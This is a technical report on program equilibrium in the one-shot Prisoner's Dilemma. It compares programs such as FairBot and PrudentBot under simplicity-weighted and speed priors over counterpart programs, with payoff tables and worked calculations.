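# Choosing a Cooperative Program Under a Simplicity Prior over Counterparts

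## Choosing a program before knowing whom it will meet

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code as input and then makes its player's moves. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mainly to find out whether players who can inspect each other's programs will cooperate where they otherwise would not. Much less work addresses how a designer should choose a program before learning which program it will meet. One approach borrows from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, a mathematical account of prediction that gives simple hypotheses more weight than complicated ones. The designer treats the unknown program, called the counterpart, as a random draw in which short programs are more likely than long ones, and submits the program with the highest expected payoff.

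### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

The usual test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So two players who each maximize their own payoff earn 1 apiece, although both would earn 3 if they cooperated.

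Handing the move to a program makes a difference only if the move can depend on the other program's text. Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), started from the observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use, and each would rather use the other's space than share. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described to Filan a more recent example, in which a charity lets an AI system decide how much to donate to other charities and publishes the system's code.

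Let u(p, q) be the payoff to the owner of program p when p meets program q. A pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same, that is, if u(p, q) ≥ u(p′, q) for every program p′ and u(q, p) ≥ u(q′, p) for every program q′. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define this for a finite set of programs in which every program halts on every other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also allows a looser convention, under which a program that never halts counts as playing a default move, such as defection. The choice matters once the possible counterparts include all programs, because many of them run forever.

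Two very simple programs are always available. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, whatever program they read. A pair of DefectBots is a program equilibrium, because a player who switches to another program earns 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates. A second kind of equilibrium uses a program that later writers call CliqueBot, which cooperates if the two submitted files are identical and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described this program in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz later presented it as an equilibrium of the game between programs. If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player has a reason to switch, so mutual cooperation is stable in a game played only once.

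### Why more than one cooperative design exists

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Oesterheld gives examples of small differences that prevent cooperation, such as an extra space, or one author writing "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" where the other wrote the same rule in the opposite order. Both authors wanted to cooperate with each other, but both earn 1. They can agree on a text if they can talk beforehand, but if they write their programs independently, perhaps years apart, they need luck to produce identical ones.

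In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) considered the obvious fix of giving the program a list of acceptable texts. They rejected it because the designer would then do all the reasoning in advance and the program would only look up the answer. A designer who does not know the counterpart would also struggle to write such a list. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work out from the other's code whether cooperating was safe.

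FairBot, their first such program, cooperates if and only if it finds a proof, in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers), that the counterpart cooperates with it. In a forum post announcing their paper, also titled *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, LaVictoire traces the idea to an earlier post, written in 2010 on the forum LessWrong by a user called cousin_it. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so long as the formal system proves only true things. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

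Two FairBots cooperate with each other if their proof searches run long enough. This is less obvious, since each program's choice seems to depend on the other's. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which says that a formal system that proves "if this statement is provable, then it is true" also proves the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both FairBots cooperate.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, though, and earns 3 where a defector would have earned 5. PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating only if it proves both that the counterpart cooperates with it and that the counterpart defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 5. FairBot passes both tests, and so does another PrudentBot. PrudentBot has to search for the second proof in a stronger system than it uses for the first, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano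 Arithmetic is consistent. If it used a single system for both searches, it could not cooperate with itself.

Some readers may feel that exploiting CooperateBot is a fault and that FairBot behaves better. Barasz and colleagues reply that this feeling comes from picturing CooperateBot as a trusting person. They give the counterexample of a cold virus that could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost certainly will not. In the game's terms the virus is cooperating, yet nobody cooperates in return by infecting friends. LaVictoire adds that any natural process that does not predict one's actions can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. LaVictoire makes an exception for cases where one cares about the other party's welfare, because the payoffs then no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma. The disagreement matters under a prior that favours short programs, because few programs are shorter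 than one that always cooperates.

Besides comparing texts or searching for proofs, a program could run the counterpart's code and copy its move, but two such programs would simulate each other without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a version that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε and simulating the rest of the time. Any chain of mutual simulations then eventually reaches an unconditional "cooperate", which each program in the chain copies. However, the program also cooperates with DefectBot a fraction ε of the time, which lowers its expected payoff there from 1 to 1 − ε (own calculation).

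The table shows each row program's move against each column program (C for cooperate, D for defect), with the payoff to the row program's owner in brackets. It assumes that the proof searches run long enough and that both CliqueBots have the same text. The moves follow from the definitions and from the theorems of Barasz and colleagues. The payoffs and everything else marked as an own calculation were calculated for this report, not taken from a published source.

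| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C (3) | C (0) | C (0) | C (3) | C (0) |
| **DefectBot** | D (5) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) |
| **CliqueBot** | D (5) | D (1) | C (3) | D (1) | D (1) |
| **FairBot** | C (3) | D (1) | D (1) | C (3) | C (3) |
| **PrudentBot** | D (5) | D (1) | D (1) | C (3) | C (3) |

### Stable pairs do not settle what to submit

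Duclaux and colleagues note that mutual defection, a pair of CliqueBots and a pair of FairBots with bounded proof searches are all program equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma. So are a pair of PrudentBots and a FairBot with a PrudentBot. Both players get 3 in these pairings and neither program can be exploited, so neither player can gain by switching. Tennenholtz proved more generally that any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, are the payoffs of some program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what the other cannot prevent them from getting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, that minimum is 1. So there is an equilibrium in which one program always cooperates and the other tosses a fair coin between cooperating and defecting, with expected payoffs of 1.5 and 4 (own calculation). If either player submits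 a different program, the other's program defects, so even the player who earns 1.5 would get at most 1 by switching.

The definition allows many equilibria and does not rank them. It also takes the counterpart's program as given. CliqueBot and DefectBot are each a best reply to themselves, but this helps a designer only if they already know which one they will face. Two designers can each pick a program from a cooperative equilibrium and still earn 1 each, as the table shows for CliqueBot against FairBot.

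The designer has to choose in advance a rule that covers every program it might meet, because the counterpart also reads code and responds to the whole rule. Having the counterpart's code at run time therefore doesn't let a program simply work out the best response to it. For example, a program that inspects FairBot, sees that it sometimes cooperates, and defects to try to get 5 will get 1, because FairBot finds no proof that the program will cooperate and so defects too.

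A designer in this position needs to estimate how likely each counterpart is, and the definition of equilibrium does not provide those probabilities. Among the five programs in the table, PrudentBot does at least as well as any other against every counterpart except CliqueBot, against which only an identical CliqueBot earns 3. CliqueBot is the better submission if the chance of meeting its exact text is greater than the chance of meeting either FairBot or PrudentBot, and otherwise PrudentBot is at least as good (own calculation).

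Barasz and colleagues came close to saying this. They looked for a sense in which PrudentBot might be the optimal program. They did not rule out that one exists, but they found obstacles to many natural definitions, partly because a counterpart can reward or punish any feature of a program. One of their examples, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot earns 3 against it and PrudentBot earns 1. They still considered PrudentBot "good enough" among the programs one might expect to meet, since nobody should expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, and they wondered whether that reasoning could be made formal. LaVictoire's post goes a little further and advises that, given plenty of computing power, one could do worse than submit a finite version of PrudentBot. Both judgements assume a distribution over counterparts without stating it.

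The comment thread under the announcement shows how much the choice of program depends on that distribution. One reader described a family of programs called pseudo tit-for-tat. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each higher level simulates its opponent against the level below and copies the opponent's move. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, and so does every level above it. Someone replied that defecting against the whole family was fine unless the higher levels were more common than CooperateBots, which occur in nature.

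That is the right kind of argument, but the comparison is slightly off. Another reader suggested a program that defects against level 0 and cooperates with all other levels. It earns the same 5 as PrudentBot against CooperateBot, so the frequency of CooperateBots doesn't affect the comparison. It earns 0 instead of 1 at level 1, and 3 instead of 1 at every level above that. Within this family, it beats PrudentBot whenever levels 2 and above are together more than half as likely as level 1 (own calculation).

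### The question in the comment thread

Further down the same thread, the discussion turned to what makes a program best. For any program X, there is an environment where X outscores PrudentBot, namely one filled with programs that recognise X, cooperate with it and defect against everyone else. A commenter then suggested that scoring the most points means scoring the most in some average environment, which leaves the question of how to define "average". One possibility, the commenter wrote, was an environment containing "bots with probability corresponding to their (Kolmogorov) complexity of code". The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so the proposal amounts to weighting counterparts by simplicity. The reply correctly noted that no strategy is dominant in all environments, but did not address the weighting.

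Under the proposal, the designer gives each possible counterpart q a weight w(q) that shrinks as q gets more complex, then submits the program p with the largest sum of w(q) · u(p, q) over all q. No paper or post seems to work out directly which program that is. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, considers an agent that faces an unfamiliar program and suggests that it may need graded confidence instead of FairBot's all-or-nothing proofs. Levine points to logical induction, a method for assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. This would help an agent that has the counterpart's code but is unsure what the code will do, whereas the designer in the comment is unsure which code will arrive.

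An answer therefore has to draw on three bodies of work that seldom cite one another. Work on program games shows what particular programs do when they meet. Algorithmic probability, which grew out of Solomonoff's theory, supplies the prior's weights and the theorems about them. Economists have studied what happens when players use only computable strategies, those a machine could carry out, and when each player's beliefs must allow for what the other actually does. Combining the three takes some arithmetic that none of them contains, which this report marks as own calculation.

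## Writing down a simplicity-weighted distribution over counterparts

The commenter's proposal to weight counterparts by simplicity is usable only after a designer decides how to measure program length, which language to measure it in, and what to do about programs that never return a move. Each choice changes how much probability goes to programs that cooperate conditionally.

### Halving the weight with each extra bit

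The usual rule gives a program of n bits the weight 2^−n. If every string of bits counts as a program, the total weight is infinite, because the 2^n strings of each length n have a combined weight of 1. The standard remedy is to admit only self-delimiting programs, which means that no program is the beginning of another. A machine that reads such a program bit by bit can detect where it ends.

The weights then add up to at most 1. If you toss a fair coin and write down the results as bits until they spell a complete program, a particular n-bit program comes up with probability 2^−n. Two different programs cannot both come up in the same run of tosses, because no program is the beginning of another. The weights are therefore probabilities of mutually exclusive events, so their sum cannot exceed 1. This is Kraft's inequality.

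Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, mention that any text can be made self-delimiting by writing each bit twice and ending with 01. A text of n bits then has length 2n + 2 and weight 2^−(2n+2). These weights add up to only 1/2, because half of all coin-toss sequences reach the pair 10, which is meaningless in this code, before they reach 01 (own calculation). *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses a language without such gaps, whose weights add up to exactly 1. The shortfall doesn't matter to a designer, because dividing all the weights by their total multiplies every submission's expected payoff by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

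### From texts to behaviours

These weights are assigned to program texts, and many texts behave alike. The probability of a behaviour is the sum of the weights of all the programs that produce it. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) defines the weight of anything a program can compute in the same way. If a language has one 3-bit text that always cooperates and four 6-bit texts that do the same less directly, the probability of unconditional cooperation is 1/8 + 4/64 = 3/16. Counting only the shortest text would miss a third of this probability.

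A theorem limits this kind of error. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses it to show that the shortest program for an output has at least a fixed fraction of the total weight of all programs for that output. But the theorem applies to finite outputs, and a program's behaviour is a rule that covers infinitely many possible counterparts, so a designer can't rely on it here.

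Summing over equivalent texts helps FairBot but not CliqueBot, which gains only from exact copies of its own text. If that text has n bits, a designer who submits CliqueBot meets a copy with probability 2^−n, however many other texts behave the same way.

### The Solomonoff prior

Anyone can compute the weight of a text by counting its bits. The Solomonoff prior adds a step. Instead of reading the coin tosses as the text itself, one reads them as a program, runs that program on a universal machine (a machine that can imitate every other), and looks at what it prints. The probability of a text x is then

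M(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that print x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare the two priors to a monkey that types the text directly and a monkey that types a program which prints the text.

When the text is a counterpart's source code, the two priors can differ greatly. A counterpart whose code repeats one line ten thousand times has almost no weight by length, but it has a respectable weight under the Solomonoff prior, because a short program can print it. The Solomonoff prior always gives a text at least a fixed fraction of its weight by length, because a short program can copy any self-delimiting text from its input to its output. The forum commenter suggested weighting by the Kolmogorov complexity of the code, which amounts to using the Solomonoff prior. Weighting by length seems to fit a counterpart that somebody typed out, while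 the Solomonoff prior seems to fit one that came out of some simpler process, such as a code generator.

The Solomonoff prior cannot be computed. To find M(x) exactly, one would have to know which programs eventually print x, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever do so. But one can approximate M(x) from below. At stage i, one runs every program of up to i bits for i steps and adds up the weights of those that have printed x. Suppose that at some stage only one program has printed x, and it is 10 bits long, so the estimate is 1/1024. Much later a 7-bit program prints x too, and the estimate jumps to 9/1024. The estimate never falls and it approaches the true value, but at no stage can one tell how far away it is, because a shorter program may still print x. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) formally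 defines a quantity as lower semicomputable if a computable sequence of fractions that never decreases converges to it.

Some programs print part of a text and then run forever without printing anything more. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* points out that, as a result, the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than the probability of the text so far. Solomonoff proposed a rescaling that removes this shortfall, which *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) mentions. In a program game, the same problem arises when counterparts never choose a move.

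### Counterparts that never return a move

The payoff u(p, q) depends on what the counterpart q does, so weighting by length does not avoid the halting problem. The designer still has to decide what happens when q runs forever.

The designer could exclude such programs, as Duclaux and colleagues do for a finite set. This is harder over all programs, because no procedure can identify the ones that always halt. Halting also depends on the pairing. For example, a program that runs its counterpart and copies the move halts against CooperateBot but runs forever against its own copy. Excluding every program that ever fails to halt would remove this conditional cooperator and keep both constant programs. The designer could instead use a language without unbounded loops, so that every program halts. But no such language can express an interpreter for all of its own programs, so its programs could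 not in general run one another.

Another option is to count a program that never outputs a move as defecting, which *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* allows. This keeps every program, but it adds the weight of all programs that loop forever to DefectBot's. The expected payoff of any submission that always halts can then be approximated from below. The first estimate treats every counterpart as defecting. Whenever a counterpart turns out to cooperate, the payoff against it rises by 3 if the submission cooperates with it and by 4 if the submission defects (own calculation). However, a submission that is ahead at one stage can fall behind later, so this method can never certify which of two submissions is better.

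The most practical option is to limit running time and treat a program that runs out of time as defecting, which makes every payoff computable. Ignoring all texts beyond some length changes the expected payoff by at most five times their total weight, so the designer can approximate the exact answer as closely as they like. But a limit also changes how programs behave. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies a FairBot that searches only for proofs of up to k characters, and notes that it defects even against its own copy if k is too small. A tight time limit has the same effect. Programs that simulate their counterparts can also run out of time, because a simulation takes at least as many steps as the program it simulates, and a counterpart that uses its whole allowance leaves the simulator no time to act on the result.

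### Charging for running time

A prior can make slow programs less likely instead of excluding them with a time limit. Leonid Levin defined a complexity measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, |p| + log₂ t, so doubling the running time adds as much as one extra bit of length. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turn this measure into a prior that gives each program the weight 2^−|p| / t.

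Schmidhuber's speed prior is older and penalizes length more heavily. It is based on a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, every program p of up to i bits gets 2^(i−|p|) steps, so short programs get more time. Each phase counts half as much as the one before. Filan and colleagues showed that, up to a constant factor, this gives each program the weight 2^−2|p| / t, so each bit of length counts twice. Schmidhuber's reasoning in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* is that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t to compute should shrink in proportion to 1/t. Filan and colleagues also prove that Schmidhuber's prior can be computed in at most exponential time and their own in at most doubly exponential time, but that neither can be computed in polynomial time.

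These priors were made for predicting sequences. If they were applied to counterparts, a counterpart's weight would change with the designer's own submission, because its running time depends on the program it reads. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's description of the speed prior suggests a fix. In it, a monkey types a maximum running time and then a program, and if the program runs out of time, its output is empty. If the game counts an empty output as defection, each pair of time limit and program has a weight that does not depend on the program it reads.

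Penalizing running time greatly reduces the weight of programs that search for proofs. A program that tries every possible text in order of length needs about 2^m attempts to reach a proof of m bits, which adds about m bits to its total under Levin's measure (own calculation). A FairBot that needs a proof of several hundred bits therefore has practically no weight, while CooperateBot and DefectBot answer at once and incur almost no penalty. Weighting by length alone barely penalizes the search, because a very large limit, such as Critch's example of k = 10^100, can be written in a few characters. Under that weighting, a FairBot that may search for an astronomically long time weighs nearly as much as one that gives up quickly.

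### What the language supplies free of charge

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* proves that for any distribution approximable from below, some self-delimiting machine produces exactly that distribution when its input is coin tosses. Saying that short programs are likelier therefore rules out almost nothing unless one also specifies the language. Solomonoff's theory requires a universal machine, and its invariance theorem shows that switching from one universal machine to another changes the probabilities by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous.

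The most important feature of the language in a program game is whether it has built-in commands for reading the counterpart's code, running it, referring to one's own code, and searching for proofs. The constant programs need none of these commands. Duclaux and colleagues count the two moves themselves as programs, and in Critch's notation the whole body of CooperateBot is "return C".

Referring to its own code adds fairly little to a program's length. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* assumes that each program has direct access to its own text, but adds that the same results hold without this access, because a program can be written to reproduce its own text. Programmers call such a program a quine, and its extra code lowers its weight.

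Running the counterpart takes little code only if the language has a command for it. A commenter in the forum thread *prisoners dilemma with visible source code* sketched a mimic in a few lines. It rebuilds its own source with a quine, runs the opponent on that source and copies the result, with a small chance of skipping the simulation. The sketch is short because the language has an evaluation command and a source of random numbers. Without the evaluation command, the author would have to write an interpreter for the whole language inside the program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* lists as advantages of simulation that it is easy to implement and that it works on counterparts such as large neural networks, about which it may be impossible to prove anything.

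Searching for proofs needs the most code: the axioms and rules of a formal system, a way to express claims about programs in it, and the search itself. If this code takes 1,000 bits and the language does not supply it, the weights of FairBot and PrudentBot each fall by a factor of 2^1000. The ratio between the two hardly changes, because both need the same code, but their weight relative to CooperateBot becomes negligible (own calculation).

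In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a language model replaces formal proofs by reading the opponent's code and inferring what it does. The submitted text doesn't have to contain an interpreter or a proof system, so a conditional cooperator might be no longer than a sentence that states its rule. Unlike a proof in a sound system, the model's reading of the code may be wrong.

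### A toy code

The code lengths below, which later calculations also use, are invented for illustration. They assume a language that supplies all four facilities, which is about as favourable to conditional cooperators as a language can reasonably be. Second-order CooperateBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. CliqueBot is omitted because it does well only against exact copies of itself.

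| Program | Length (bits) | Weight | Units of 1/4096 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 1/8 | 512 | 49.0% |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1/8 | 512 | 49.0% |
| FairBot | 8 | 1/256 | 16 | 1.5% |
| Second-order CooperateBot | 10 | 1/1024 | 4 | 0.4% |
| PrudentBot | 12 | 1/4096 | 1 | 0.1% |

The weights add up to 1,045 of the 4,096 units that make a total weight of 1, and the two constant programs account for 1,024 of them. The other 3,051 units would belong to programs that the toy code leaves out. Because the total is below 1, a self-delimiting code with these lengths exists. For example, CooperateBot could be 000, DefectBot 001 and FairBot 01000000.

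Even in this favorable language, the three conditional programs together hold only 2% of the weight, and the choices described above change that figure a lot. If every bit counts twice, as in Schmidhuber's prior, their share falls to about 0.05% before any penalty for running time. Adding a 3-bit program that loops forever, and scoring it as defection, would double the weight on unconditional defection to 1,024 units.

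The conditional programs get more weight if the prior decays more slowly with program length. *Algorithmic Temperature Induced by Adopted Regular Universal Turing Machine* (2025) argues that the weight shrinks by a factor between 1 and 2 with each added bit, depending on the machine, with halving at one extreme. With a factor of 1.5, the three conditional programs would hold about 10% of the weight (own calculation).

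### Whether simplicity is the right guide

The main advantage of a simplicity prior is that it covers every program without singling out particular ones. The programs in the literature are ones somebody found interesting, and a designer who lists likely counterparts by hand tends to leave out whatever nobody has thought of. Meulemans and colleagues describe the Solomonoff prior as combining Occam's razor, which favours simple hypotheses, with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations.

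*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* also calls the Solomonoff prior universal because, up to a constant factor, it gives each object at least as much probability as any other distribution that is approximable from below. If the real population of counterparts follows a distribution that takes 50 bits to describe, the prior gives each counterpart at least about 2^−50 times its true probability. That guarantee is good enough for predicting a long sequence, since Meulemans and colleagues note that the total prediction loss grows only with the logarithm of this factor, here about 50 bits. But a designer who submits one program for one game has no observations to learn from, so the factor of 2^−50 remains. I would therefore not rely on the guarantee here, and weighting texts by their length doesn't provide it anyway.

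The main objection is that people usually write counterparts for a purpose, which a program's length doesn't reflect. In his conversation with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of a program that cooperates if the fifth character of the other program is an "a". The rules allow this program, but nobody has a reason to submit it, and it still gets a fair amount of weight because it is short. This particular program does little harm, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in its text gives a program of the same length that does the opposite. Exactly one of the two cooperates, whatever the designer submits.

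The same swap causes trouble when applied to FairBot. It produces an 8-bit program that defects if it finds a proof that the counterpart cooperates, and cooperates otherwise. DefectBot earns 5 against this program and CooperateBot earns 0. Length weighting gives it the same 16 units as FairBot, although hardly any author would want to write it. The toy code leaves out such mirror images, so it favors cooperation more than a strict simplicity prior would. Only a judgement about what authors want justifies the omission.

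CooperateBot raises the same doubt, because it holds almost half of the toy weight. An author who wants a high payoff has no reason to submit it, since DefectBot earns more against every counterpart whose move does not depend on its opponent's code. LaVictoire points out that natural processes can count as CooperateBots, which supports giving it some weight. The prior therefore looks more plausible for a counterpart that nobody designed than for a rival's submission. A designer who expects a rival could multiply each weight by the chance that a purposeful author would choose that program. But to estimate that chance, the designer needs a view of which programs the author expects to face.

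## Calculating which program earns the most

Once the designer has settled on weights, every program A they could submit has an expected payoff:

EU(A) = the sum, over all counterparts B, of w(B) · u(A(B), B(A))

Here w(B) is the weight of B, A(B) is A's move after reading B, and B(A) is B's move after reading A. The function u gives the payoff to A's owner for those two moves, so u(D, C) = 5. The sum is finite because no payoff exceeds 5 and the weights add up to at most 1. Dividing the sum by the total weight gives an average payoff per game.

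A's text determines A's move in each term, and it can also change B's move, because B reads it. If no counterpart's move depended on A's text, DefectBot would be the best submission under every prior.

### Counterparts that react only to how A treats them

Suppose B's move depends only on the move A makes towards B. Then B has one response to cooperation and one to defection, so there are four possible pairs of responses. The table shows what A earns against each pair.

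| Reaction of B | A cooperates | A defects | Best move for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 5 | Defect |
| Always defects | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| Mirrors A's move | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Reverses A's move | 0 | 5 | Defect |

A should cooperate with mirrors and defect against everything else. Each of A's moves affects only one term of the sum, so the designer can maximize each term separately. Multiplying a term by a positive weight doesn't change which move maximizes it, so cooperating only with mirrors is best under every prior over counterparts of these four types (own calculation).

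CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot roughly fit the first three rows, and PrudentBot is the best reply to each of them. If those were the only possible counterparts, the designer could submit PrudentBot without estimating any probabilities.

The classification cannot hold exactly for all programs, because a perfect mirror that met a perfect reverser would have to make both the same move as its counterpart and the opposite one. FairBot mirrors a program only if it can prove what that program does. Duclaux and colleagues settle what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot, a case that Critch, Dennis and Russell left open in 2022. CupodBot defects if it finds a proof that its counterpart defects, and cooperates otherwise. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the text of a length-limited FairBot produces CupodBot. The formal system Duclaux and colleagues use treats the two moves symmetrically,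 so the same swap turns any proof about one program into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves when they meet. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

A also has to recognise the mirrors, and no general procedure can determine how an arbitrary program will react. A must make the same move against all counterparts it cannot tell apart. Suppose such a group contains unconditional cooperators with weight a, unconditional defectors with weight b, mirrors with weight m and reversers with weight r. Cooperating with the whole group earns 3a + 3m and defecting earns 5a + b + m + 5r, so cooperation is better only if 2m > 2a + b + 5r. A's best move therefore depends on the weights, even though each counterpart reacts only to A's move towards it.

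FairBot defects whenever its proof search fails, and this formula shows when that is the right default. The search fails on every DefectBot, and DefectBot has 512 units of weight in the toy code. Cooperating when the search fails would earn more than defecting only if the mirrors among those opponents had more than 256 units of weight. All the conditional programs in the toy code together have 21 (own calculation), so defecting is the right default there.

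### Ranking the five programs

The prior also matters when B's move depends on how A treats some other program. Second-order CooperateBot, for example, looks only at how A treats CooperateBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot, FairBot and copies of itself, and defects against DefectBot and PrudentBot. FairBot can prove that second-order CooperateBot will cooperate with it, so it cooperates too. PrudentBot finds no such proof and defects.

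The table gives the payoff to the owner of each row program against each column program, along with the column program's toy weight in units of 1/4096. The last two columns give the average payoff under the toy weights, first against all five programs and then excluding CooperateBot and DefectBot (own calculation).

| | CooperateBot (512) | DefectBot (512) | FairBot (16) | Second-order CooperateBot (4) | PrudentBot (1) | All five | Without the constant programs |
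|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.99 | 2.62 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.96 | 1.00 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.02 | 3.00 |
| **Second-order CooperateBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.02 | 2.90 |
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.53 | 2.86 |

Write c, d, f, q and p for the weights of CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot, second-order CooperateBot and PrudentBot. PrudentBot's total is 5c + d + 3f + q + 3p, which is 2560 + 512 + 48 + 4 + 3 = 3,127. Dividing by the total weight of 1,045 gives 2.99. Subtracting the rows for FairBot and DefectBot from PrudentBot's row leaves two short expressions:

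- PrudentBot minus FairBot = 2c − 2q
- PrudentBot minus DefectBot = 2f + 2p

PrudentBot earns almost a full point more than FairBot because it gets 5 against CooperateBot, where FairBot gets 3, and CooperateBot has nearly half of the weight. PrudentBot loses 2 points against second-order CooperateBot, which defects against it, but that program has only 1/128 of CooperateBot's weight.

PrudentBot's lead over DefectBot is much smaller, at 34 units out of 1,045, or about 0.03 points per game. DefectBot exploits CooperateBot just as well, so the lead comes entirely from cooperating with FairBot and other PrudentBots, which together have less than 2% of the weight. Under these weights, exploiting unconditional cooperators is worth about thirty times as much as cooperating with FairBot and PrudentBot.

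No program could do better than PrudentBot against these five (own calculation). FairBot and PrudentBot never cooperate with a defector, so a program can earn at most 3 from each, and it can earn at most 1 from DefectBot. The remaining choice is how to treat CooperateBot. Defecting against it earns 5c, but second-order CooperateBot then defects, so the total from the two is at most 5c + q. Cooperating earns 3c and lets the program defect against second-order CooperateBot for 5q, a total of 3c + 5q. Defecting against CooperateBot is better as long as c is more than twice q.

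Removing the two constant programs from the counterparts changes the ranking considerably. PrudentBot has no program left to exploit, and second-order CooperateBot still defects against it, so its average falls from 3.00 to 2.62. FairBot earns 3 against every remaining program. CooperateBot loses only to PrudentBot, the rarest program, and earns almost as much as FairBot. DefectBot falls from second place to last because every remaining program defects against it.

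FairBot earns more than PrudentBot here because CooperateBot is absent. PrudentBot earns more again once CooperateBot has more than 4 units of weight. DefectBot's weight d does not appear in 2c − 2q, so a designer choosing between these two programs can ignore how common DefectBots are. The choice depends on whether programs that cooperate with everyone are more common than programs that check how others treat them. Oesterheld thinks the programs that check may well be more common when the author knows the literature on program games.

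FairBot is the best of the five in this smaller population, but not the best possible program. A copy of FairBot with one extra line, which defects if the counterpart's text is that of second-order CooperateBot, would earn 5 against that program instead of 3, raising the average to 71/21, or about 3.38 (own calculation). Narrow tricks like this help when the population is known exactly, but they gain almost nothing under a broad prior.

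### Adding the swapped versions of FairBot

Swapping the two moves in the condition that FairBot tries to prove, in its response, or in both gives three more programs of the same length. The toy code leaves them out, although a strict simplicity prior would give each one 16 units, the same as FairBot. This table shows what four submissions earn against each version, assuming unlimited proof searches in Peano Arithmetic (own calculation).

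| Counterpart | PrudentBot | FairBot | DefectBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only if it proves cooperation (FairBot) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Defects only if it proves cooperation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cooperates only if it proves defection | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Defects only if it proves defection (CupodBot) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

PrudentBot, FairBot and DefectBot each earn 11 points in total against the three added programs, so the gaps between their scores don't change. CooperateBot earns only 3 and falls further behind.

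### Telling a mirror from an unconditional cooperator

PrudentBot leads the first ranking because it treats CooperateBot and FairBot differently. This is difficult because both cooperate with a program that cooperates. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program cannot tell them apart if it considers only how the counterpart treats that program. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves that such a program, X, cooperates with FairBot. It then proves that FairBot's search succeeds and that FairBot cooperates with X. X therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

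This is why PrudentBot examines how the counterpart treats a third program, DefectBot. Oesterheld told Filan that he finds this test rather hacky. He thinks what matters is whether the counterpart would still cooperate if one defected against it. That is the difference between the first and third rows in the table of reactions, and the DefectBot test only approximates it. For example, a program that defects against the exact text of DefectBot and cooperates with everything else passes the test, so PrudentBot cooperates with it and earns 3 where defecting would have earned 5 (own calculation).

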